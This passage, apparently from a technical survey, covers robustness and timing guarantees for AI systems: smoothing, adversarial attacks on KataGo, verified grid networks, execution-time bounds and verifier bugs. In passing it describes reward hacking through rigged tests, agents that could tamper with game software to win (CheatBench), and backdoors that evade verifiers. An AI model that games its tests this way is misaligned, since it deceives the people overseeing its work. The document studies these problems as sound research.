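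The guarantee is worst-case with respect to the attacker. If p is at least as high as the estimate, no change shorter than R can alter g's answer, however it is designed. Zhao therefore counts smoothing as a worst-case method although it relies on random noise. The estimate of p is probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, an unlucky sample will produce a false certificate up to once in 1,000 attempts on average. A developer can cut that chance to one in a billion, which only shrinks the best-case radius from 1.9 to about 1.8.

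The certificate applies to the answer g would give using all possible noisy copies, but in practice g's answer comes from a vote over a limited number of them. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, and g gave no answer on 12% of ImageNet photographs because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer on 1%. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can deliberately create near-ties, so that g often gives no answer.

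Sutton and colleagues object that certifying robustness with random noise is inefficient, because in high dimensions it can take exponentially many noisy copies to find a single error. This is a good argument against using noise to search for f's errors, but smoothing doesn't need to find them because its guarantee applies to g. If 100,000 noisy copies agree, the guaranteed radius is the same in 150,528 dimensions as in 3,072. However, the noise vector is longer in higher dimensions, so to guarantee a radius of 1.9, f has to recognise a small image through noise of length 28 and a large photograph through noise of length 194. Cohen and colleagues reply that larger images stay recognisable with more noise per value, which partly offsets this difficulty.

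### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

A board game has no small changes of this kind, because a move is either legal or not, but a similar gap between ordinary and hostile conditions still appears. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. It picks moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Its developers measure the size of this search in visits per move, and with more than about 64 visits KataGo is better than any human.

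Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network for its output on any position but couldn't see its weights. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Without search, KataGo plays like one of Europe's top 100 professionals, and the attacker beat that version in all 1,000 games, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

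The attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that KataGo still evaluates its position as winning, even many moves after the game is lost. The attacker is otherwise a poor player. *Human games*, another page of the project, reports that Tony Wang, a novice, beat the attacker convincingly. Human experts can also learn the ring attack and use it against KataGo without a computer's help.

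KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The retrained networks beat the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to beat it, repeating this for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program.

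| Defence | Type of attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Same network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024 network) | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, by an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
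| Same network and attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Training this attacker took 6% of the computation used to train the network it beat. The separately trained ring attacker took less than 5%.

Known attacks rarely worked against the defences. With 4,096 visits, the nine-round network lost only 4% of games to an attacker that won 81% when the network had 512 visits. But each defence failed against at least one new attack, usually another version of the ring, which humans find no harder to counter than the original. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it.

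These appear to be the newest published attacks on KataGo, and its current networks may be harder to beat. KataGo is very strong against opponents who play normally. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, and most observers had expected him to lose, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The ring attacker beat KataGo without a head start, even though the attacker loses to a novice.

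*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a digital card game. Two programs that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points when each faced an opponent trained to exploit it. Each opponent was trained only once, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

Proofs are possible for small parts of Go. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems for which exact solvers have proved whether a group of stones can survive against every possible reply. These proofs cover local fights, whereas the ring attack exploits KataGo's judgement of a whole game.

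Experience with language models is more encouraging. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training a model against an automated attacker that hides hostile instructions in the material the model reads. The model's resistance rose fairly steadily, including on tests that the developers had kept out of training. However, KataGo's defended networks also did well against existing attacks but lost to attackers newly trained against the finished network. A rising score on a fixed set of tests therefore can't rule out that a newly trained attacker would defeat the language model too.

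### When engineers should assume an adversary

Zhao links probabilistic robustness to safety and adversarial robustness to security, and would settle for probabilistic robustness where nobody is attacking. Under this division, a team protecting a bank's face recognition from fraud needs worst-case guarantees, but failure rates are enough for a team building a crop-sorting machine.

Worst-case (adversarial) training can make a system less reliable when nobody is attacking it. Ford and colleagues found that it lowered a network's accuracy on images with severely altered contrast from about 85% to 55%, and that it also lowered accuracy on images with fog. A car's camera encounters fog far more often than a deliberate attack. For such cases, Zhao proposes training that looks for the widest cluster of errors around an image instead of the single worst error, because a wide cluster causes more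 failures under random noise. How to do this efficiently was still an open question when Zhao proposed it.

The line between safety and security is less clear for a system that strangers can reach. Let q be the share of demands that come from attackers, p the probability of failure on an ordinary demand and a the probability that an attack succeeds. Then

P(failure) = (1 − q) · p + q · a

If the failure rate without an attack, p, is one in a million and attacks succeed 90% of the time, attackers cause half of all failures once they account for about 1 demand in 900,000. Engineers can estimate p by testing, but they have no comparable way to estimate the attackers' share of demands, q, because it depends on what other people want and know. q can also jump overnight, as it could have for any public Go server when Wang and colleagues published the ring attack. A low failure rate measured before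 such a jump doesn't reliably predict the rate afterwards. If q is unknown, developers can dependably limit its effect only by keeping the attack success rate low, which requires worst-case methods or a safeguard that works whatever the AI does.

Some systems face adversarial inputs without any attacker, because an optimiser picks the inputs. Suppose a planning program generates many candidate routes for a robot, a neural network scores each one for safety, and the program chooses the highest score. The network wrongly gives a top score to 1 dangerous route in 10,000. If errors are independent and every wrongly scored route outranks the good ones, the chance that the program chooses a dangerous route is

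1 − 0.9999^N

where N is the number of candidates. With 100 candidates this is about 1%. With 1,000 it is 9.5%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. The network's error rate on random routes is the same throughout. A more thorough search makes the robot more dangerous, although nobody involved means any harm.

Training can have the same effect. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyses a scheme in which one model sets programming problems for another and is rewarded most when the solver succeeds at a certain rate. If the problem-setter is allowed to write the tests, it can write one that passes at random at exactly that rate, whatever the solver does. Because such a test increases the reward, an optimiser will tend to find it. *CheatBench* (2026) tests finished agents for this kind of behaviour. A model is instructed to win a game of chess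 or Go and has access to the folder containing the game's and the opponent's software, so it might win without playing well.

Whether an engineer should assume an adversary therefore depends on how the inputs are produced. Sensor noise, weather and wear don't depend on the model's mistakes, so a failure rate measured under the right operational profile covers them, but not inputs chosen by a person or program that gains from the model's errors and can try repeatedly. For the robot, the designer could cap the number of candidate routes, or have a simple program measure the winning route's distance from known obstacles before the robot moves.

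## Guarantees on solution quality and time to solution

A program that plans a robot's route has to find a good answer in time for the robot to use it. The same is true of AI systems that schedule trains or divide electricity production among power plants. An answer is feasible if it satisfies every constraint, and optimal if it is feasible and no other feasible answer is better. A guarantee therefore has to limit both how far the answer can be from feasible and optimal, and how long the system can take to produce it.

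### Proven limits for power grids

Grid operators decide how much each power station should produce so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost, without overloading a line or letting the voltage leave its permitted range. Engineers call this problem optimal power flow. They describe a grid by its buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Operators solve the problem again whenever demand or the weather changes, and planners may need answers for hundreds of thousands of scenarios. A neural network trained on solved examples can predict an answer far faster than a conventional solver, but following the prediction may overload a line.

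In *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020) calculated the worst answer such a network could give. They trained small networks for seven grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each customer's demand vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. They then encoded each network exactly as a mixed-integer program and used a solver to search the whole range of demands for the largest constraint violation.

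For the 118-bus grid, the largest line overload in 100,000 training and test cases averaged 15.6 megawatts over five trained networks. The true worst case was 510.8 megawatts, 32.7 times as large. Across all the grids, the worst case averaged 6.7 times the largest violation in the data. On a 57-bus grid, the method proved that no demand in the range would overload any line.

The worst-case cost is harder to compute because the optimal answer also changes with demand. Venzke and colleagues gave the solver equations that only an optimal answer satisfies, and it searched over predictions and optimal answers together. On the 118-bus grid, the worst excess cost was 1.6% of the cost at full load, compared with 0.2% in the data. On the 162-bus and 300-bus grids, the search had not finished after three hours.

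A low cost is of little value unless the plan is also feasible, because a plan that breaks limits can be cheaper than any plan that respects them. The 300-bus network's test answers cost 0.02% less than the optimum on average, but the largest line overload in each answer averaged 96 megawatts.

The worst cases occurred at the edges of the permitted range of demand. Operators can therefore train a network on a wider range than they will use. Narrowing the range by eight percentage points at each end cut every worst-case figure to less than a fifth of its original value on the three grids where the researchers tried it.

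Changing how a network is trained can also help, but it doesn't always improve both cost and feasibility. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) added the equations that an optimal solution must satisfy to the training objective. On a 162-bus grid, this lowered the worst line overload from 1,224 to 475 megawatts but raised the worst excess cost from 58% to 69%.

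Both studies used a linear simplification of the grid's physics. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) used the full equations, on grids of up to 793 buses. Its voltage networks predict the voltage at every bus, and formulas then give the line flows and the power stations' output. Voltages are per unit, so 1 is the grid's nominal voltage.

After ordinary training, the 793-bus voltage network exceeded a voltage limit by at most 0.01 in 5,000 test cases, but the verified upper bound on the violation was 53.0. The researchers then trained a second network, repeatedly using bound propagation to calculate an upper bound on the worst violation and penalising the network for that bound.

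| 793-bus voltage network | Ordinary training | Training against the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voltage violation in 5,000 tests | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Verified bound on the voltage violation | 53.0 | 0.35 |
| Average error in the demand implied at each bus | 10.5% | 15.1% |
| Training time | 19.9 hours | 28.3 hours (1.42 times as long) |

The true worst case is at least 0.01, the maximum found in testing, and at most 53.0, the proven bound. An untested input may be much worse than any tested one, but the worst case may still be far below the bound because the verifier's approximations allow combinations of values that can't occur together.

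The worst violation is between 0.01 and 53.0 for the ordinary network and between 0.05 and 0.35 for the retrained network. These ranges overlap, so they do not prove that retraining reduced the true worst case, but the operator now knows its size much more precisely.

Much of the 53.0 is probably slack. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, can only try to prove or disprove that a violation stays below a given level, so Giraud and colleagues ran it repeatedly with different levels. For the 793-bus grid, they stopped the search after 300 seconds and kept the lowest level proven by then. When they narrowed the range of demand almost to a single point, even the retrained voltage networks still had large bounds, although a network's output can hardly vary over so small a range.

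Even 0.35 is too large for normal operation, since grids usually keep voltages within about 0.1 of nominal. The retrained network's voltages also imply a demand at each bus that differs from the real demand by 15.1% on average. The proof therefore covers the state the network predicts, which isn't quite the state of a grid that meets its customers' full demand.

Giraud and colleagues tested networks that predict only the power stations' settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. These meet demand exactly, but they were at most 140 times as fast as solving the whole problem conventionally, while the voltage networks were up to 60,397 times as fast. The verifier also could not bound their line flows, because the solver computes those by repeated approximation. For both types, the study reports costs only on test cases, where the answers were at least 95.8% cost-optimal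 on average.

### Checking each answer

An operator does not need a guarantee for every possible demand if a quick check can show that today's answer is good enough. Suppose a feasible plan costs 103, and somebody has proven that no feasible plan can cost less than 100. The plan is then at most 3% more expensive than the best one:

(103 − 100) / 100 = 3%

This holds whether a neural network, a conventional solver or a lucky guess produced the plan.

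The lower limit comes from a branch of mathematics called duality. Suppose a town needs 15 megawatts for an hour. Stations A and B can each supply up to 10 megawatts, at a cost of 5 per megawatt from A and 10 per megawatt from B. A network outputs a plan to take 9.4 megawatts from A and 5.6 from B, which costs 47 + 56 = 103.

To find a lower limit, choose any price λ per megawatt. At that price the town's power would cost 15λ. A plan can cost less only by using stations that are cheaper than λ, and each of those has a limited capacity. Every feasible plan therefore satisfies

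cost ≥ 15λ − Σ capacity × max(0, λ − station's cost)

where the sum runs over the stations. With λ = 10, the limit is 150 − 10 × 5 = 100. With λ = 9, it is 135 − 10 × 4 = 95, which is still valid but would certify only that the plan is within 8.4% of optimal. A poor choice of price can make a good plan look worse, but it can't make a bad plan look good.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) applies this idea to a linear version of the power-grid problem. One network predicts the plan and another predicts the prices. If the gap between the plan's cost and the lower limit is small enough, the system returns the plan. Otherwise it calls a conventional solver, much as a runtime monitor switches to a fallback controller.

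Both predictions must be feasible for the check to work. *Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) describes repair layers that ensure this. For example, if the predicted plan produces too little power, the layer raises every station's output by the same fraction of its remaining capacity so that supply equals demand. In this version of the problem, the plan may overload a line but incurs a very large penalty for doing so. A plan with a small certified gap can therefore have little unnecessary overloading.

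Klamkin and colleagues tested the system on 240,000 demand cases for each of three grids. The table shows how many times faster the system was than a conventional solver on 24 processors when they trained the networks for a 1% gap.

| Buses | Gap of at most 0.5% | At most 1% | At most 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 1.9 | 1,783 | 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 50 | 388 | 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 64 | 925 | 1,113 |

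The speed depends on how often the networks miss the target. On the smallest grid, with a 0.5% limit, the running times suggest that about half the cases went to the solver.

The guarantee on the gap covers every case, including any an attacker chooses. This is a considerable advantage over relying on average performance, since Klamkin and colleagues cite work in which similar networks had average gaps below 1% but worst-case gaps above 100%. The speed-up, however, is only an average. A case that fails the check takes as long as the solver needs, so the system's guarantee on time is no better than the solver's.

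Tight lower limits are also harder to find for the full grid equations than for linear problems, so even an optimal plan may fail the check because the proven limit is too low. *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025) uses conformal prediction to narrow the gap between a plan and this limit, but the narrower gap holds at a stated confidence instead of with certainty.

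### Using predictions that may be wrong

Sometimes the best choice depends on future events, so nobody can compute it in time. Algorithms with predictions then use a forecast but limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024), a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper, explains the approach with the ski-rental problem. Buying skis costs as much as renting them for 10 days, and the skier doesn't know how many days the season will last. A company faces a similar choice between renting cloud servers and buying its own.

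With perfect foresight, the skier would buy at once if the season lasted at least ten days and rent otherwise. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. The skier then pays at most 19 when the best choice would have cost 10, and no fixed rule can guarantee a ratio below 2 for every purchase price. A skier who trusts a forecast completely has no such guarantee. If the forecast predicts a short season but the season lasts 100 days, the skier pays 100 to rent instead of 10 to buy.

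Kumar and colleagues introduce a parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower value means more trust in the forecast. With λ = 0.5, the skier buys on day 5 if the forecast is for ten days or more, and on day 20 if it is for fewer. The main cases are:

| Forecast | Actual season | Skier pays | Best possible | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 30 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 10 | 1.4 |
| Long | 5 days | 4 + 10 = 14 | 5 | 2.8 |
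| Short | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Short | 30 days | 19 + 10 = 29 | 10 | 2.9 |

For any purchase price, the skier pays at most 1 + λ times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the optimum if it is wrong. These limits are 1.5 and 3 for λ = 0.5, and 1.1 and 11 for λ = 0.1. The second limit holds however the forecast was made, even if an opponent supplies it.

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) studies the best possible trade-offs. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) reports that, for fixed rules, nobody can improve one of the two limits without worsening the other. That result is for the worst forecast, and a rule can still do better on others. In *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025), the skier buys on day 10 if a short season is forecast. This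 costs nothing extra if the forecast is right and at most 1.9 times the optimum if it is wrong, instead of nearly 3 times.

A forecast can also be a probability distribution over the length of the season. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) finds a similar trade-off for such forecasts. If the purchase price is b, any rule that keeps its extra cost proportional to √b when the forecast is perfect must risk an extra cost of at least order b·log b when the forecast is badly wrong.

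These ratios are useful for costs, where paying three times the optimal rent may be acceptable. They can't replace a safety limit, because three times the permitted current may destroy a power line.

### How long a computation can take

A feed-forward network, in which data pass once through a fixed series of layers, does the same amount of arithmetic for every input. Venzke and colleagues' network for the 118-bus grid has 99 inputs, three layers of 50 units and 18 outputs. One answer therefore takes

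99 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 50 + 50 × 18 = 10,850 multiplications

The amount of computation a search needs is not fixed. Branch and bound may settle one problem immediately and split another into millions of subproblems. A language model that reasons step by step uses roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, but the number of words depends on the question and partly on chance. A developer can set a time limit on the search or reasoning, but the system may not have an answer by then.

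A fixed number of operations does not guarantee a fixed running time. A processor fetches data much faster if they are already in its cache, a small fast memory. Graphics processors often share memory with other parts of the computer, so another program can delay the network. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) gives an example in which the developers could not guarantee a 100-millisecond deadline with ordinary floating-point arithmetic because its timing is hard to predict.

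A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take to run on given hardware. To prove an upper bound, an analysis tool examines every path through the program and assumes the slowest behaviour that it can't rule out. Suppose a program reads memory a million times, and each read takes 1 nanosecond from the cache or 100 from main memory. If 99% of reads use the cache, the million reads take about 2 milliseconds in total. If the tool can't prove that any read uses the cache, its bound for the reads is 100 milliseconds.

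The longest time measured in a test, by contrast, can underestimate the worst case. *Deep Neural Network Approach to Estimate Early Worst-Case Execution Time* (2021) points out that testers can't assume they have tried the slowest input or started the processor in the least favourable state. As with voltage violations, the true worst case lies between the longest measured time and the proven bound.

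Better hardware can narrow this range. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024), in *Work-in-Progress*, designed a processor for neural networks with 16 cores, each with its own memory. A neural network has no branches that depend on the input, so a compiler can decide in advance when each core may use the shared memory. Engineers can then combine the worst-case times of the separate parts into a bound for the whole network. The researchers had built the main hardware components but had not yet finished the compiler or measured performance.

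### Probabilistic limits on running time

Some systems can tolerate an occasional late answer, such as a video service that can skip a frame. For these, engineers can use a probabilistic execution-time bound, a time that the program exceeds with at most a stated probability. *From Tracepoints to Timeliness* (2025) notes that such methods are much less pessimistic than traditional analysis but need careful assumptions about the hardware and the conditions of use.

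The allowed probability of missing a deadline can be tiny. A controller that runs 100 times a second runs 360,000 times an hour. To miss fewer than one deadline per billion hours, it can miss at most about 3 in 10¹⁵.

Engineers often extrapolate to such probabilities with extreme value theory. Toba, Yano and Azumi (2025), in *Generalized Inequality-based Approach for Probabilistic WCET Estimation*, object that the result depends on where the analyst decides that the extreme values begin, for which no definitive rule exists. They start instead from an inequality that holds for any distribution of running times. If X is the running time, b is a time limit and k is any positive number, then

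P(X ≥ b) ≤ E[Xᵏ] / bᵏ

where E[Xᵏ] is the average of the running time raised to the power k. With an average of 10 milliseconds, k = 1 shows that at most 10% of runs take 100 milliseconds or longer. If the average fourth power is 12⁴, k = 4 lowers the limit to about 1 in 4,800.

Rare slow runs can make this bound very loose, because raising their times to a high power gives them enormous weight. Toba and colleagues found this in Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving cars. For one of its programs, the bound at a probability of 1 in 1,000 was about twice the longest observed time. They replaced the powers with functions that level off for large values, which gave tighter bounds on such data.

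The inequality is proven only for the true averages. In their artificial tests, Toba and colleagues estimated these averages from a million samples, then gave limits for probabilities as low as 1 in 10¹⁵. If something delays a program for ten seconds once in ten million runs, a million measurements have about a 90% chance of missing it, and the calculated limit could then be far too low. Engineers would need additional evidence about the hardware to rule out such delays.

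*Worst-Case Convergence Time of ML Algorithms via Extreme Value Theory* (Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan, 2024) tests extreme value theory as a way to forecast the longest time that machine learning algorithms take to train and that neural-network controllers take to reach a goal, such as bringing a robot to its destination. Even when a controller's computing time per step is fixed, the number of steps it needs can vary. The forecasts were accurate in 57% of training cases and 75% of controller cases, which makes them useful for planning but too unreliable for a safety guarantee.

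Their introductory example, a server that applies filters to photographs, shows a typical error. From 419 response times, they forecast the longest response in the next 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 requests. All four central forecasts were 0.3 to 0.7 seconds too low, although the actual longest times, about 17 seconds, fell within the stated 95% ranges.

### Time to solution by restarting

Many solvers make random choices, so one run may fail where another succeeds. If it is easy to check an answer, an operator can keep restarting the solver until it finds a good one. Suppose each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The formula for failure-free tests, with success and failure exchanged, then gives the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success:

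R = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole number. The 99% time to solution is R multiplied by the time per run. A solver that succeeds in 20% of runs needs 21 runs, and one that succeeds in 0.1% needs 4,603.

"Success" can mean finding an optimal answer or only one that meets a stated quality standard. For the power grid, it could mean finding a plan with a certified optimality gap of at most 3%, so the operator would know when to stop searching without knowing the optimum.

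Researchers widely use time to solution for quantum annealers, machines that use quantum effects to search for good solutions to optimization problems. Longer runs usually succeed more often, so *Speeding up Quantum Annealing with Engineered Dephasing* (2024) defines the time to solution using the run length that minimizes it. Suppose a run of 1 millisecond succeeds 0.1% of the time, a run of 100 milliseconds 20%, and a run of one second 90%. These run lengths give times to solution of 4.6, 2.1 and 2 seconds, so two one-second runs take slightly less time than 21 runs of 100 milliseconds.

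Published solution times may leave out part of the wait, all of which matters to an operator with a deadline. *Readiness of Quantum Optimization Machines for Industrial Applications* (2017) counts 5 microseconds for each run on a D-Wave annealer, so 4,603 runs would take 23 milliseconds. But *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing* (2017) notes that programming the machine and reading out the answers take several times as long as the annealing.

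Extra certainty takes relatively few additional runs if the assumptions hold. With a 20% success rate per run, 31 runs give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, and 93 runs reduce the chance that every run fails to one in a billion.

However, the success probability p is itself an estimate. If a tester sees one success in 1,000 runs, the 95% confidence interval for p is about 0.0025% to 0.56%. The number of restarts needed for a 99% chance of at least one success then ranges from about 830 to 180,000. *Energy landscapes of combinatorial optimization in Ising machines* (2024) therefore calculates a probability distribution for p.

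The success rate also differs between problems. Suppose half of an operator's problems have a success rate of 20% per run and the other half 0.1%. The average is about 10%, and the formula then gives 44 runs. Those runs solve nearly all the easier problems but only 4% of the harder ones, so the operator gets an answer in time for about 52% of problems instead of the intended 99%. Researchers often report a median time to solution, which has a similar weakness because half the problems take longer.

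Finally, the runs must be independent. *MAX 2-SAT with up to 108 qubits* (2013) describes independence as a good approximation for an early D-Wave machine. It would be a poor approximation for a language model that tends to repeat its mistakes, as Kelly and colleagues found.

### Inputs that make a system slow

Attackers can choose inputs that delay a system as well as inputs that make it err. They might look for problems that make a solver search longer, questions that make a model write much longer reasoning, or grid conditions under which a predicted plan fails its check. Average speeds, probabilistic time limits and times to solution measured on ordinary inputs do not cover such cases.

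Testers can look for slow inputs before an attacker does. Tizpaz-Niari and Sankaranarayanan used an automatic tool to search for them in their experiments on training algorithms. But a failed search does not prove that no slow input exists, so a system with a hard deadline still needs a proven execution-time bound or a timer that stops the computation.

The system needs an answer ready in case the timer runs out. A grid operator could keep the last safe plan if it is still feasible under the new demand. An attacker could then no longer delay the answer, but could still force the grid onto a more expensive plan.

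## What a proof about a neural network leaves uncovered

The verified bound for the 793-bus grid network covers the voltages the network predicts, which differ slightly from those of a grid that meets its customers' full demand. Every proof about a neural network leaves some gap like this between what the verifier proves and what an engineer needs proved. The gap can come from the specification, the set of inputs, the computer's arithmetic, a bug in the verifier or the physical world around the network.

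### Specifications that a verifier can read

Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so most researchers instead try to prove that small changes to a labelled test image don't change the network's answer. Even this weaker property is hard to state well for networks that locate objects. Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark based on the object detector YOLO. Its network outputs 845 boxes per image, and the property holds if at least one box still reports the same object after any small change. A network could pass this test while its other boxes reported pedestrians who weren't there, and a car that relied on that network would keep braking unnecessarily.

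A second network can supply the missing definition. In another VNN-COMP benchmark, a generator network produces a camera image of a car at a specified distance, and another network estimates the distance from that image. The generator's only inputs are the distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The verifier can check whether the estimate stays close to the specified distance for all values of those five inputs within given ranges. A benchmark for taxiing aircraft works similarly, but uses two numbers, each between −0.8 and 0.8, to represent every change in the surroundings.

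These proofs cover more realistic changes than pixel noise, but only in images that the generator can produce. If its training images contained no snow, the proof probably doesn't cover snow. If the generator places a car 18 metres away when it should be 20, a network that reads 18 metres as 20 will pass verification. The two networks were trained together, so they could easily share a mistake like this. Engineers can inspect a sample of the generated images, but that is testing rather than proof. The problem is much smaller for a network like ACAS Xu, whose inputs are distances, angles and speeds.

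### Inputs outside the proof

A proof guarantees nothing about inputs outside X, and for proofs about small changes to test images, almost every input in service is outside. Suppose somebody takes two photographs of the same scene at CIFAR-10's size, and each of the 3,072 colour values differs by more than two steps only 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the second photograph lies within two steps of the first everywhere is

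0.99^3,072 ≈ 4 in 100 trillion

A proof for the first photograph would therefore almost never apply to the second. Certified accuracy is still useful evidence about how a network behaves, but the individual proofs guarantee almost nothing about future camera images.

The contest's traffic-sign networks, trained on German signs, show how much accuracy can change outside the inputs a proof covers. The most accurate network correctly classifies 96.45% of German test signs, but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese signs, even though the comparison includes only types of sign that Germany also has. The contest's 45 properties cover small changes to at most nine German photographs, so proving all of them would not have revealed this drop.

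The set of inputs that a proof covers can also include impossible inputs while leaving out ones that matter. In the indoor-robot benchmark, a single number describes the camera's movement, but the verifier receives a minimum and maximum for each of 5,376 pixel values and lets the values vary independently. The set therefore contains many images that no camera movement could produce, which makes the proof harder, yet it covers only tiny movements.

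Control systems with few inputs offer the best answer to the input-set problem. In the cersyve benchmark, the proofs cover every permitted state. The verifier has to show that a system in a certified safe state will still be in one after the next step, so a system that starts in a certified state never leaves them. However, the network under verification includes a mathematical model of how the system moves, so the guarantee depends on that model's accuracy. A runtime monitor can also check whether each input is within the limits of X and switch to a fallback if it isn't. This check is easy with five measurements and may seldom trigger the fallback, but if X consisted of boxes around test photographs, practically every frame would trigger it.

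### Different arithmetic in the deployed network

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with exact numbers. A real computer rounds. The common 32-bit format stores 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent 16,777,216 but not 16,777,217. As a result, the order of a calculation matters:

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 = 0  
16,777,216 − 16,777,216 + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic, both lines give 1.

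Jia and Rinard used rounding errors to attack verified networks in 2020, but their method works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still exclude the output the deployed program produces, because the program may add the same numbers in a different order.

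For example, a program that adds up 512 ones, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it, gets 512. Interval propagation in that order also gives exactly 512. If the program starts with 16,777,216 instead, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the final answer is 0. The order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and how many images the program handles at once, and it can change from run to run.

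Szász and colleagues hid sums of this kind in a network that reads handwritten digits, so that an unusual result would make the network give wrong answers. On a graphics processor, one version read 98.11% of digits correctly when given ten images at a time, but 0.11% when given one. They tested ten verifier set-ups, including β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN, two of the methods inside α,β-CROWN. All ten detected that backdoor, but none detected a version triggered by the computer's precision or the hardest of the versions triggered by the order of addition. The hardest backdoor never activated in any of the eight environments the researchers tried, so a user might never encounter it, but the verification gave no basis for ruling it out.

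These were sabotaged networks. In an ordinary network, rounding usually changes the output very slightly and matters only when two answers are nearly tied. Engineers can also keep the precision and order of operations constant in the deployed program, so that bound propagation using the same order and rounding rules is sound for that program.

If the order can vary, finding the exact highest and lowest results may be very hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. A verifier could use a cautious limit instead. By a standard result in numerical analysis, the rounding error in a sum of n numbers, added in any order, is at most

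(n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|

where u is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For the sum above, this allows an error of about 1,026 in either direction. The range then includes 0, so the verifier would refuse to give a proof. For an ordinary unit that adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values total 100, the limit is only 0.006. A verifier would have to carry these errors through every layer, which loosens its bounds, and it would have to know what precision the hardware really uses. Szász and colleagues don't offer a verifier that is sound for deployed networks, and they expect that any such tool will need strong assumptions about the deployment.

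### Bugs in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs of its own. In the 2023 contest, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every property in the vision-transformer benchmark. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the organisers later established that the result was unsound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, created a set of false properties to expose such errors. They built it as follows:

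1. For each network, generate 20 random inputs with random labels, and choose ten of them to receive a counterexample.
2. For each of those ten, pick a point near the edge of the permitted changes and a wrong label for it.
3. Train the network to give the wrong label at that point by a very small margin, and the right label at the points an attack tries. Keep the attacks from the last 300 rounds of training, so that correcting one error doesn't bring back another.
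4. Attack the finished network from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, then with a second collection of attacks. Discard any planted counterexample if an attack finds one in the same region.

Attacks failed to find 206 of 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, so a developer who relied on attacks alone would have declared the regions containing those 206 safe. The counterexamples are hard to find because they lie in tiny pockets. Zhou and colleagues measured the average distance from a planted error to the nearest input they could find that the network answered correctly. It was 0.00026 in one network and 0.00073 in another, where the permitted changes to the input were 0.5 and 0.2 respectively.

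Several verifiers "proved" safety properties that were false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two modes, proved all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values with their means. The 2023 version of Marabou proved 29 of 30 false properties on three other networks. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither could process the vision transformers. No verifier gave a false proof on the remaining 21 networks. This is limited evidence of soundness, because a verifier also gives no false proof when it runs out of time.

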